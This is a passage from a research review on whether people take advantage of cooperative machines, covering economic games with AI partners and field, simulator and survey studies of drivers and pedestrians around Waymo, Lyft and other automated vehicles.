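The clearest finding of no penalty for AI partners comes from a study of groups rather than pairs. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), 236 people played ten rounds of a public goods game, a kind of prisoner's dilemma with several players. Each group had three people and one bot, which the researchers presented as either a human or an AI. In every round, each member received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four members.

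Contributions began at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to about 30 to 40, whichever label the bot had. People gave an average of 0.4 tokens less when the bot was labelled "AI", and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than five tokens in either direction. The researchers chose this margin after registering their study plan. Five tokens is 5% of what each person had to spend but about 12% of a typical contribution, so people could still be giving modestly less when the bot is labelled "AI".

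This result may be weak evidence of how people treat a machine they meet face to face, for two reasons. First, participants saw only the total contribution, so they could not tell what the bot had done. Second, the bot always gave everything in some groups and nothing in others, but this made no significant difference to what people contributed, so it is not surprising that they did not react to its label either.

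The payoffs also made it impossible to exploit the machine alone. A token in the pot returns 1.5/4 = 0.375 tokens to each member. Someone who keeps a token therefore gains 0.625, while the other three members, the machine and two people, each lose 0.375.

Mutzner and colleagues make a similar point about the human majority. They contrast their result with an earlier experiment that did find a penalty, where participants believed all their partners were machines. On a road, a driver can usually see which vehicle has braked, so the experiments with pairs seem closer to a merge. The group game is a better model of a queue, where holding up one automated vehicle also delays the people behind it.

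### Repeated games and conversation

In a repeated game, unlike a one-shot game, the machine can respond to being exploited. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) studied repeated games in *Playing Against the Machine*. They had 234 people in British university laboratories play the prisoner's dilemma with either OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 or another participant. Each person played seven matches, and each match had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Both players got 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing.

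Participants who played the AI without any communication cooperated in 49% of rounds. GPT-5.2 nearly always began by cooperating and then mostly followed tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move. Cooperation broke down in 64% of these matches, and the person defected first in almost every case. Always defecting was the best-fitting strategy for about 40% of participants.

Against this partner, however, constant defection did not pay. A match lasted five rounds on average. Always cooperating would earn 5 × 30 = 150 points, while always defecting would earn 37 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four:

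37 + 4 × 17 = 105

The loss of 45 points was worth £3.60 if the researchers picked that match for payment. Participants seem to have learned this to some extent. Both sides cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three matches and in 52% in the last three. People also tend to cooperate more as they gain experience playing each other, so the AI's retaliation may not fully explain the increase.

A single conversation had a much larger effect. Participants cooperated in 84% of rounds when they could chat with the AI before a match, and in 85% when they could chat before every round. They cooperated about eight percentage points less with another person under the same rules, so the machine penalty disappeared and may even have reversed. By the last three matches, the gap between human and AI partners was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

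No human pairs played without chat, so the experiment does not show whether there was a penalty for conversation to remove. The sessions in which people chatted with the AI took place in Lancaster and the others in Birmingham, so differences between the two groups of students could have affected both comparisons. Anwar and Georgalos also gave participants 120 seconds to chat with the AI before each round, to allow for delays in its replies, but only 40 seconds to chat with a person.

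Other experiments also suggest that communication helps. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022), about 60% to 80% of participants made and kept a promise to cooperate when their partner did the same, whether the partner was a person or an AI. Wang and colleagues also let people communicate with AI agents in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), but only agents with a fair persona drew as much cooperation as human partners. Purely cooperative agents drew less.

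Repetition alone does not explain why studies disagree. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found a penalty for machines in repeated games but not in one-shot games, the reverse of what we would expect if repetition always protected machines. However, their games had a fixed end, and a player near the end of such a game has little to lose by defecting. Strangers at a junction won't keep meeting and don't have two minutes to talk. They can signal with indicators, headlights and changes of speed, but no experiment described here tested whether such brief signals would have the same effect as a conversation.

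### What participants knew about the machine

People can know that a partner is a machine without knowing that it will cooperate. Karpus and colleagues never told participants that the AI always cooperated, and Mutzner and colleagues did not reveal how their bot made its choices.

The penalty was largest when players had already seen the machine cooperate, which is the closest case to a vehicle that everyone knows will yield. It was 41 percentage points for second players in the Trust game and 21 points at the last move of Reciprocity, compared with 13 points in both chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, where players did not yet know their partner's choice. Knowing the partner's choice did not cause this by itself, since most second players shared with a person who had cooperated. If the same pattern holds in traffic, people will take the most advantage of an automated vehicle once it has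 visibly started to slow down. This is an inference from different games with different payoffs, and only about 50 people in each group reached the last move of Reciprocity.

People's general experience of AI may matter too. Few participants in 2019 can have had a long conversation with an AI system, but many had by 2026, which might help explain why students cooperated so readily with GPT-5.2. It cannot be the whole explanation, because other recent experiments, described by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues and by Petrova, found less cooperation with machines. In the older experiments that March reviewed, people also generally acted more selfishly and more rationally when computers were involved.

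### Is it wrong to exploit a machine?

One objection to this line of research is that taking advantage of a machine does not wrong it. On this view, exploitation is wrong because it leaves a victim worse off, and a program without feelings or interests cannot be worse off. Karpus and colleagues themselves note that exploiting a non-sentient AI may often be rational.

This objection is a good one for most of their experiments. A second player in the Trust game who shared with the AI gave up 30 points, or 60 cents, to give a program 70 points that were worth nothing to anyone. Taking the 100 points harmed nobody, so it was not exploitation under the four-part test. Part of the machine penalty may reflect participants' correct judgement that nobody would be hurt.

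The same reasoning does not apply on the road. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues reply that people are unlikely ever to build machines that benefit no human. When a pedestrian makes an automated taxi brake, its passenger loses time and may be hurt if the stop is sudden. Even if the taxi is empty, the next customer waits longer, the drivers behind have to slow down, and the company loses money. These losses meet the third condition of the test, a loss to the other side, just as a human driver's would, except that the taxi yields and someone else bears the loss.

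According to this reply, the wrong in exploiting an automated vehicle depends on the people affected rather than on the machine. Delaying an empty vehicle on an empty street does very little harm, but blocking a full one in heavy traffic may delay dozens of people. Someone outside the vehicle often cannot tell which they are doing.

If people exploited machines only because they believed it was harmless, they would stop when it harmed a real person. The results of Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues suggest that many do not. Some people may forget about the person behind the machine, or care less about someone they do not deal with directly. Japanese participants, by contrast, reported some guilt about exploiting an AI even though nobody lost anything.

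Some objections to exploiting machines do not depend on immediate harm. Bazazi and colleagues worry that treating AI partners badly could encourage habits that people carry into their dealings with each other. Karpus and colleagues worry that machines that learn from interacting with people may come to predict less cooperation and offer less in return.

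## Do human drivers take advantage of cautious automated vehicles?

Drivers on real roads risk a crash, so they may be more careful around machines than the players in the laboratory games were. Most studies of how people drive around automated vehicles measure following distance. A more direct test of exploitation is gap acceptance, the choice to enter or cross a space in traffic. Researchers measure it by the smallest distance or time a driver accepts. If drivers expect an automated vehicle to brake for them, they should accept smaller gaps in front of it than in front of other cars. One large study of real traffic found that they do, but its measurements have problems. A road experiment with a car that only looked self-driving found no clear difference.

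### Smaller gaps in front of Waymo vehicles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes short recordings of traffic in which its vehicles' sensors track nearby road users ten times a second. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) used a program to search 25,906 of these recordings for cut-ins, in which a driver changes lane into the space just ahead of another vehicle. They found 706 cut-ins ahead of a Waymo and 3,172 ahead of a human-driven vehicle, all within 25 metres of the vehicle behind. They measured the gap from bumper to bumper at the moment the car crossed into the lane.

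| Measure | Ahead of a Waymo | Ahead of a human-driven vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap at entry | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap, speeds matched | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gaps from 5 m to under 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the vehicle behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |
| Median minimum distance | 12.10 m | 13.21 m |
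| Median speed lost by the vehicle behind in the next two seconds | 2.4 km/h | 1.4 km/h |

The two-metre difference between the median gaps is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups overlap a great deal. If someone picked one cut-in of each kind at random, the gap ahead of the Waymo would be smaller about 57% of the time. The counts don't mean that people cut in on Waymos less often, because each scene contains one Waymo and usually several other cars.

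Cut-ins ahead of a Waymo happened at higher speeds than those ahead of other vehicles, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only cases where the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. This left 291 cut-ins ahead of a Waymo and 1,007 ahead of other vehicles. The difference in median gap narrowed only slightly, to 1.74 metres.

But the smallest gaps were rarer ahead of the Waymo. If drivers were simply bolder towards it, we would expect more gaps under five metres as well. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo's reliable braking prevents such small gaps from lasting. Measurement error could also contribute. The position of the Waymo's own bumper is known exactly, but its sensors have to estimate the positions of both vehicles in every other pair, sometimes from 75 metres away. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) attributes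 errors in the data to sensor noise, blocked views and Waymo's own smoothing of the tracks. Random errors would create more very small gaps and more large ones between other cars. They would not by themselves shift the median by two metres, but blocked views might, if the sensors miss the tightest cut-ins between distant cars.

### Do the smaller gaps amount to exploitation?

In 91.4% of the cut-ins ahead of a Waymo, the car cutting in was at least as fast as the Waymo when it entered the lane. Alhuraish and colleagues interpret the larger speed difference as a sign that drivers approach the Waymo at a higher closing speed and expect it to accommodate them. But a faster car in front is pulling away, which makes a small gap safer. (In another passage they write that the Waymo was the faster vehicle, which contradicts their own median.)

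Differences in speed could explain much of the two-metre difference. The speed advantage over the vehicle behind was about 3.1 km/h (roughly 0.85 metres per second) larger for drivers who cut in ahead of a Waymo than for those who cut in ahead of other people. At steady speeds, that would widen the gap by an extra 1.7 metres in two seconds. Matching cases by the speed of the vehicle behind does not remove this effect, because the speed of the vehicle cutting in can still vary. Many of these drivers may simply have overtaken a slower vehicle and moved back in soon afterwards.

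The cut-in that the researchers replay as a representative example is unusual because the Waymo was already closing in on the other car when that car entered the lane, which was true of only 61 of the 706 cut-ins. The driver enters 7.6 metres ahead and brakes, the gap shrinks to 5 metres, and at one point the Waymo is 1.1 seconds from a collision.

The distance measurements also conflict. The researchers define minimum distance as the smallest bumper-to-bumper separation during the whole lane change, including the moment of entry. It can never exceed the gap at entry, yet its median is 12.10 metres for lane changes ahead of the Waymo, compared with a median entry gap of 7.58 metres, so at least one of the two figures can't match its definition. The minimum distance may have been measured between the vehicles' centres, which would add roughly a car's length, but this is a guess. The difference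 between the two groups is also smaller for minimum distance, at 1.1 metres.

The median lane change lasted 0.6 seconds, just above the program's 0.5-second minimum. The program may therefore have discarded many shorter events, or counted brief sideways movements as lane changes. Neither problem would necessarily create a difference between the groups, but both make the exact size of the difference hard to trust.

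The recordings were probably made by March 2021. *Sharing the Road* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) gives that month as the date of the dataset's first release and counts 103,354 segments in it. Alhuraish and colleagues describe 104,000 scenarios, which suggests that they used the same recordings. If so, the drivers encountered Waymo's software before the company made it more assertive, and many had probably met few automated vehicles.

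Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the smaller gaps. Drivers may deliberately take gaps they would not take in front of a human driver, because they know the Waymo will yield. Or they may have learned, perhaps without noticing, that the Waymo brakes reliably, and so correctly judge a smaller gap to be safe.

Drivers who exploit the Waymo and drivers who use good judgement both expect it to brake if it has to. The four-part test distinguishes them by whether they hinder the Waymo and would have held back if it were not going to yield. A driver who pulls in eight metres ahead and keeps pulling away barely affects it, whereas one who pulls in and then brakes for a turn forces it to slow down. The median Waymo lost only 1 km/h more speed than the median human-driven vehicle, and some of that difference may come from the Waymo restoring a longer following distance. Most of these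 cut-ins therefore look more like close lane changes than exploitation, but some of the 61 in which the Waymo was closing in could be exploitative.

### A car that only looked self-driving

*Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. The experiment varied whether a car looked self-driving independently of how it drove, because an observational study cannot separate people's reactions to the two. The car was a 2018 Cadillac with Super Cruise, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. It looked ordinary on some trips, and on others it had "self-driving" lettering, an equipment pod on the roof and an illuminated rear sign that read either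 "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF".

The researchers combined these three appearances with two driving styles. In the automated style, Super Cruise kept strictly to the speed limit and the driver's hands stayed out of sight. In the manual style, the driver's hands were visible and the speed varied, up to 5 mph above the limit. The researchers made eight trips with each of the six combinations on Maryland highways in 2019.

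A vehicle entering the lane ahead counted as a cut-in if it left a gap of less than 0.6 seconds. The median Waymo gap of 7.58 metres was similar, since a vehicle travelling at 45 km/h covers that distance in about 0.6 seconds. A vehicle behind counted as tailgating if it stayed within one second of the car for at least 20 seconds.

| Behaviour of nearby drivers | No label | "Automation OFF" | "Automation ON" |
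|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in closely, of those entering the lane ahead | 51 of 431 (11.8%) | 58 of 455 (12.7%) | 59 of 414 (14.3%) |
| Tailgated, of those following | 75 of 675 (11.1%) | 105 of 743 (14.1%) | 72 of 705 (10.2%) |
| Moved to a lane further away while passing | 31 of 1,231 (2.5%) | 54 of 1,300 (4.2%) | 74 of 1,386 (5.3%) |
| Looked at the car for more than two seconds | 35 of 1,200 (2.9%) | 354 of 1,246 (28.4%) | 404 of 1,312 (30.8%) |

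Neither the label nor the driving style made a statistically significant difference to cut-ins. Across both signs, 13.5% of the drivers who moved in ahead of the labelled car cut in closely, 1.6 percentage points more than for the unlabelled car. Drivers who passed the labelled car were about twice as likely to move to a lane further away, and those who stayed in the next lane took longer to pass.

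The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect of the label on close cut-ins. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a decrease of about 2 percentage points to an increase of about 5, which would make close cut-ins nearly 50% more common. If the label increased close cut-ins by 3 points, an experiment of this size would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

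The label made no significant difference to tailgating overall, but drivers tailgated less when the sign read "ON" than when it read "OFF". This is the opposite of what we would expect if people took more liberties with a car that they thought was driving itself. The evidence is weak, however, because it comes from one of many comparisons, and a test across all six combinations found no significant difference. The rate for "ON" was also close to the rate for the unlabelled car, so the "OFF" sign may be the one that changed behaviour. (One of the study's tables gives 735 followers for "ON", apparently a misprint, since its other counts and its statistical test agree on 705.)

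Novelty is probably a bigger limitation. No company was testing self-driving cars in the area, and people in 28 passing vehicles seemed to be photographing the car. Drivers who had never encountered an automated vehicle had no chance to learn that it would yield, and the game theory suggests they must learn this before they can exploit it. But novelty cannot explain the differences between the "ON" and "OFF" signs, because the car looked almost identical in both conditions. The experiment suggests that a label alone does not make inexperienced drivers much bolder, but experienced drivers might react differently.

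### A field test of gap acceptance

Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), a separate team from Soni and Fox, found in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* that drivers in the Netherlands made bolder choices. The researchers asked 18 men to drive their own cars on a quiet road. A professional drove a Toyota Prius the same way on every run, but on some runs the car had a fake laser sensor and a "self-driving" sticker.

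In each run, the participant waited at a car park exit while the Prius approached at 40 km/h, and lowered his hand at the last moment when he would still have pulled out. Participants chose significantly smaller gaps when the Prius looked automated. Before the last three runs with the apparently automated car, the researchers gave all but one of the men a written description of it. Those who read that it drove very safely and predicted other people's behaviour accurately then lowered their average gap from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds. Those who read that it sometimes failed to detect its surroundings did not change their gaps significantly.

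After pulling out, participants followed the Prius and then overtook it when it slowed down. They followed it equally closely whether or not it looked automated, although Alhuraish and colleagues cite this study as evidence of closer following. After the reassuring description, however, they moved back in closer ahead of the apparently automated car, leaving 1.3 seconds instead of 1.7. Soni and colleagues note that the differences appeared only when the Prius was behind the participant or approaching. In those positions, the Prius has to do much of the work of keeping a safe distance, whereas a driver following it has to keep that distance himself.

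Participants who had followed the car before overtaking it also left smaller gaps afterwards as they encountered it more times. This is consistent with people learning that the car was safe, though practice on the same road could have the same effect.

The gap result shows only what drivers were willing to signal. Nobody pulled out in front of the approaching Prius, so a misjudgement could not hurt anyone. The participants were all men, mostly with technical backgrounds, and the researchers had shown them how to recognise the apparently automated car. In an early British pilot by the transport research organisation TRL, a few participants felt more confident about pulling out in front of an automated vehicle, but most just judged whether the gap was big enough.

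### Following and passing

Several studies have found that people follow automated vehicles more closely than human-driven ones. This is not a clear case of exploitation, because a close follower does not make the vehicle ahead give up time or space. Tailgating is also dangerous, and it may depend on trust that the vehicle ahead will not brake suddenly.

The closer following may not reflect a change in attitude either. In *Beyond behavioural change*, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024) examined data from the self-driving cars of the ride-hailing company Lyft and found three other causes of the shorter gaps behind these cars. In the recordings, drivers behind automated cars were in different traffic conditions from drivers behind human-driven cars, the automated cars drove more steadily, and their driving differed from that of human leaders in other ways. Drivers might therefore have followed an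 equally steady person just as closely.

On highways, the pattern also depends on speed. Huang and colleagues compared 229 cases of a person following a Waymo with 1,246 of a person following another person. Drivers followed the Waymo more closely than they followed a human driver at speeds below 42 km/h, but left it more room above 103 km/h. People passing a Waymo also kept about 0.8 metres further away to the side, although this comparison rests on only 63 cases. Huang and colleagues suggest that drivers may be curious about the vehicles and feel more in control at low speed. The difference by speed matches the game-theoretic prediction that people take less advantage of others when a mistake could do more harm, but it could also mean that they trust the vehicles less at high speed.

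*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) found that people in a driving simulator spent 28.5% of their following time at short distances when few trucks were automated and 18.1% when more of them were. Differences between individual drivers were larger than any effect of the trucks.

### Junctions where everyone has to stop

At a junction with stop signs on every approach, drivers have equal priority and must work out who goes first. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares how people behaved at such junctions towards Waymo's vehicles and Lyft's more cautious ones. At each moment of the approach, the researchers calculated which vehicle would arrive first if neither changed speed. If the automated car was due to arrive first but the human driver went ahead, the driver may have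 sped up or refused to slow down. This seemed to happen more often with Lyft's cars, and Rahmani and colleagues conclude that drivers tended to take advantage of them.

That conclusion fits the prediction that people exploit the more cautious machine, but the braking figures support it less clearly. For each encounter, the researchers calculated the hardest braking the second vehicle would have needed to avoid a collision.

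| Who went second | Lyft data, crossing | Lyft data, merging | Waymo data, crossing | Waymo data, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car, after a person | 0.65 m/s² | 0.54 m/s² | 0.39 m/s² | 0.38 m/s² |
| Person, after another person | 0.61 m/s² | 0.59 m/s² | 0.53 m/s² | 0.58 m/s² |
| Person, after an automated car | 0.88 m/s² | 0.85 m/s² | 0.69 m/s² | 0.89 m/s² |

When a driver went ahead of an automated Lyft car, the car needed to brake about as hard as people did when another person went ahead of them. Waymo cars needed to brake less. People who went after an automated car needed to brake the hardest. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that these drivers slowed down late because they were unsure whether the car was yielding.

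Hesitation by the Lyft cars could also explain why people so often went ahead of them. In crossing encounters, a Lyft car reached the crossing point an average of 7.4 seconds after the human driver had left it, compared with 4.7 seconds for a human driver in the same position. If a car sits at the line, another driver may go first to end the wait, which would be assertiveness rather than exploitation. The two companies also recorded their data in different places, so local driving habits may explain some of the difference between their results.

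### What drivers say they would do

People say they are more willing to mistreat automated vehicles than the road studies suggest. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, surveyed 495 people in China and 503 in South Korea. Each participant read 11 traffic scenarios involving either an automated vehicle or a human driver, and rated how likely they were to behave aggressively. Participants reported stronger intentions to bully automated vehicles than human drivers, and men and younger people reported more aggressive intentions than women and older people.

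The researchers defined bullying as improper or violent behaviour meant to damage or obstruct another vehicle, which differs from exploitation. For example, one scenario asks about overtaking a slow car on the right, which may be rude or unsafe but does not rely on the other car giving way.

Peng Liu, who led the survey, describes three related ones in *Social interactions between human and machine drivers* (2022). In one, 956 people watched a video of a car braking aggressively in front of another. They judged this less harshly when the car behind was automated, but only if the questions reminded them which kind of car it was. This resembles the weaker guilt people reported after exploiting a machine in the laboratory. In another, 622 people rated how angry annoying driving behaviours would make them, and those who imagined an automated vehicle behaving this way reported more anger.

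However, the survey that came closest to measuring everyday courtesy found that people were about as willing to be patient and considerate towards automated vehicles as towards ordinary ones, and about as willing to be impatient and inconsiderate. Liu suggests that people may treat automated vehicles differently only when the situation involves bad driving.

None of these surveys recorded how the participants drove. People risk nothing by ticking a high number on a questionnaire, and the questions draw their attention to a vehicle's automation, which they may not notice in traffic. The Maryland drivers did notice the self-driving label, but they gave the car more room when passing and did not cut in significantly more often. They lived in a different country from the survey participants and had little experience of such vehicles, so their behaviour does not prove that people's intentions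 have no effect on their driving. The survey results might also apply to only some drivers. In a study by Ma and Zhang that Liu describes, only people with aggressive or moderate driving styles intended to behave more aggressively towards automated vehicles. An average over all traffic could easily hide a change among a minority of drivers.

### Has bolder driving led to more crashes?

Crash records from Waymo's driverless service don't show its vehicles running into drivers who cut in front of them, which should sometimes happen if people often cut in too closely. The records also don't show people hitting the vehicles from behind more often, which should happen if people follow too closely or misjudge when an automated vehicle will stop.

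*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas and years. The three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. Per mile, Waymo's vehicles rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did, and other drivers rear-ended them 40% less often. Waymo's overall rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower.

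These figures help explain why earlier research linked automated vehicles with rear-end crashes. Liu cites a finding that more than 60% of automated-vehicle crashes were rear-end crashes. In the IIHS comparison, Waymo's rate of being rear-ended was 60% of the human rate, while its overall crash rate was 32% of the human rate. Being rear-ended therefore made up nearly twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' crashes (0.60/0.32 ≈ 1.9), even though it happened less often per mile.

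These rates are based on fairly few crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's vehicles had 64 such crashes of all types in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. At the human rate, they would have had about 200. Researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. People leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the true human rate is probably higher than the rate in police records, which would make Waymo's advantage larger. However, the human mileage came from regional totals, and those drivers may have used different roads than Waymo's vehicles and driven at different times of day.

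A low crash rate is good evidence that, even if people drive more boldly around Waymo's vehicles, this has not made the vehicles more likely to crash than human drivers. It is weaker evidence that people do not drive more boldly around them, because a vehicle that reacts quickly can prevent the crash that a reckless cut-in would otherwise cause. The vehicle would still brake hard and lose time, which crash reports leave out. A more direct measure of exploitation would be how often other drivers force a Waymo to brake, compared with how often they force a human driver to brake in the same traffic.

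## Do pedestrians take advantage of vehicles that always stop?

Pedestrians have more to gain than drivers from a vehicle that always stops, because fear of being hit usually keeps them on the kerb. Millard-Ball thought that people in some cities might end up crossing wherever they liked. Researchers have looked for early signs of this around slow shuttle pods and cars disguised as driverless, in virtual reality, and in interviews. In virtual reality, people crossed far more boldly when they knew the car would stop. On real streets, many people still doubt that the vehicle will stop, and few have deliberately got in its way.

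### Driverless pods in Greenwich

*Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse, 2022) tested the prediction in the London borough of Greenwich. In the winter of 2018, four driverless electric pods carried passengers through a space shared with pedestrians and cyclists. Each pod was labelled "driverless", travelled at about 9 mph and carried a steward who could take control. Before the trial, 267 people who lived or worked in the borough rated the risk of being a pedestrian near traffic. They rated the risk about the same for automated and human-driven vehicles, so they did not expect automation to make walking safer.

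Two researchers then discreetly watched 330 people encounter the pods. Of these, 66 arrived at an unmarked crossing point while a pod was approaching.

| Choice at the crossing | Share of people | Stepped out with the pod 10 m away or less | Sped up | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed in front of the pod | 48% | 53% | 19% | 9% |
| Crossed behind it | 41% | 96% | 0% | 30% |
| Waited for it to pass | 11% | – | 0% | 29% |

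Only 11% of pedestrians waited for the pods, compared with 35% to 40% in earlier studies of human-driven vehicles at unmarked crossings. Game theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the pods' low speed could also explain it. A pod takes about 2.4 seconds to cover ten metres, while a car at 50 km/h takes 0.7 seconds. Hulse did not compare the pods with human-driven vehicles moving at a similar speed at the same spot.

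Hulse describes the crossings as showing "diminishing initial boldness". People stepped out confidently, but as the pod got closer, some hurried and others slowed down and went round behind it. Their boldness faded within a few seconds, during a single crossing. The study did not follow anyone across encounters, so it does not show whether people grow bolder with exposure. Hulse thinks they might, as they gain experience and watch what happens to others.

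The people who walked behind the pod let it go first, so they did not take advantage of it. The 32 people who crossed in front may have made it slow down. The four-part test for exploitation requires a loss, but the researchers did not systematically record how the pods reacted, so we cannot tell how many of these crossings caused one.

The other 264 people met a pod while travelling along its route. When the pod came towards them, 95% moved aside, and when it came from behind, 73% did. Before the trial, 54% of people had walked in the middle of this space or spread out across it. Hulse concludes that pedestrians did not take more risks around the pods. That seems right for the people who met a pod along the route, but the crossing data are too ambiguous to support it.

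### Play, obstruction and saving time

In Greenwich, men deliberately held up a pod in 2 of 264 encounters, or 0.8%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.7%. One man stayed in front of the pod so that it had to crawl along behind him, then made an aggressive gesture and let it through. The other put his face almost against the door, which made the pod stop, and gestured delightedly at whoever was inside.

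In *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, Moore, Currano and colleagues (2020) fitted ordinary cars with fake laser sensors and "Driverless Vehicle" stickers, and hid the driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat. Interviews suggested that the disguise fooled most pedestrians. Across five studies in three countries over four years, the researchers saw ten instances of what they call griefing, a term for harassment in online games. They prefer it to "bullying" because some of the people meant no harm. In their summary of these incidents, Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, say they ranged from playful curiosity to aggression and included purposely stepping in front of the car.

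Ten instances of griefing is an average of two per study. Without a count of everyone who encountered the cars, there is no way to calculate a rate, but the low number suggests that griefing was unusual even when the cars were a novelty. Moore and colleagues write that it is unclear how long griefing will take to subside, which implies that they expect it to. Game theory predicts no such decline among people who cross to save time, because they have a reason to keep doing it.

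People who live with driverless vehicles describe taking advantage of them both for fun and for practical reasons. For *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025) interviewed 52 residents of American cities where the vehicles operate. One said it had become "really fun to play with them" by waiting until the last second and then stepping off the kerb. A cyclist rode more and more slowly in front of a Cruise robotaxi until it stopped completely, both as a game and to see what it would do. A third person said it was easy to merge or walk in front of the cars because "they will stop".

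These motives affect traffic differently. Someone who enjoys making a car brake may do it occasionally, and someone who only wants to know whether it will stop can find out in a few tries. But someone who steps out to save time could do it on every walk to work. Testing the cars still matters because it can teach people that stepping out is safe.

Interviewees mentioned caution more often than any of this. Of the 52, 19 described being more careful around the vehicles and 17 described letting them pass, while 10 described people taking advantage of them. One person could mention several behaviours, including those of drivers and cyclists, and the figures count mentions, so they do not measure how common each behaviour is. Many interviewees were familiar with the vehicles, since 26 of the 34 who said how often they encountered them on foot did so at least once a week.

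Interviewees who trusted the vehicles or found them reliable were more likely to mention people taking advantage of them, and those who distrusted the vehicles were more likely to mention caution. We would expect this pattern if people become bolder as they learn that the vehicles stop. But the interviews cannot show whether the trust or the boldness came first, and the researchers compared many pairs of themes, so some of the associations may be due to chance.

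### A virtual street where the car always stops

Şahin and colleagues told people that automated cars would always stop. Their 36 participants in Germany, with an average age of 25, wore virtual-reality headsets and delivered pizzas across a busy street. Traffic came in two waves, about three seconds apart. Participants could step into the gap, forcing the second wave to brake, or wait until all the cars had passed. The first car of the second wave was either automated or driven by a person, who might or might not stop.

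Participants earned one point for each delivery, plus a bonus point if it was quick enough. In half of the conditions, they could get the bonus only by stepping in front of traffic. The researchers also varied who else was on the street: no one, a police officer, a mother and child who waited for all the traffic to pass, or a person who walked out and stopped the traffic.

After adjusting for differences between participants, the researchers estimated a 73% chance of crossing in front of an automated car and a 26% chance of crossing in front of a human driver whose reaction was unknown. Participants could also ask a human driver to stop by making a gesture and pressing a button, which worked half the time. Among cases where the risk of a crash was the same, the estimates were nearly equal, at 71% for automated cars and 72% for human drivers.

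Şahin and colleagues conclude that people respond to the risk rather than to the automation. However, participants asked the human driver for permission and crossed once the driver had agreed, whereas they could step in front of the automated car without asking. Equal crossing rates therefore do not show that people were equally considerate. The result does not necessarily conflict with the machine penalty in laboratory games, where people cooperated less with a machine even when they expected the same behaviour from it.

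The table shows how much each companion changed the chance of crossing compared with being alone, in percentage points.

| Who else was there | Automated car, certain to stop | Human driver, reaction unknown | Human driver, equal crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | −36 | −12 | −49 |
| Person who walked out | +26 | +37 | +12 |
| Mother and child who waited | 0 | +1 | −19 |

The police officer restrained people even when the car was certain to stop. Şahin and colleagues treat the officer as a mere cue of authority, because crossing was not illegal in the game. But the officer caught people half the time, and anyone caught lost all the points for that delivery. In an urgent delivery, waiting earned one point. Crossing in front of an automated car with the officer present earned two points half the time and nothing otherwise, so it also averaged one point:

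0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

With no officer, crossing earned two points for certain. The officer's presence therefore cancelled out that gain, so the result is clearer evidence that people respond to penalties than that they respect authority. Participants had to guess the odds of getting caught.

The person who walked out had a strong effect, partly by setting a bad example and partly by stopping the traffic, which made it safe for the participant to follow. The researchers point out that this turned a decision to jaywalk into a decision to free-ride.

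The mother and child did not affect whether participants crossed in front of automated cars. They did discourage participants from crossing in front of human drivers when the crash risk was equal, perhaps by making them more careful. Most participants said they would follow the rules around children in real traffic. The experiment may underestimate the influence of bystanders, since participants did not find the virtual street very realistic and no real child was watching.

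### Streets with large robotaxi fleets

Field data on how people cross in front of robotaxis are scarce, even from cities with large fleets. Alhuraish and colleagues compared thousands of lane changes in front of Waymo's vehicles and other cars. A similar study of pedestrians would compare how often people on the same streets step out in front of robotaxis and other cars, and how hard the vehicles have to brake. Alozi and Hussein come closer to this by modeling encounters between automated vehicles and people walking or cycling. They found that cyclists tended to be less cautious than pedestrians, and that the vehicles usually slowed down and left enough room. But this comparison does not show whether either group behaves differently around human drivers.

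Surveys suggest that some people intend to be bolder around automated vehicles. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of how pedestrians respond to automated trucks, describes an earlier questionnaire in which 493 people in Australia reported a stronger intention to cross in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones in risky situations. Unlike the people surveyed in Greenwich, they also thought crossing in front of automated vehicles was less dangerous. Neither survey measured how people actually cross.

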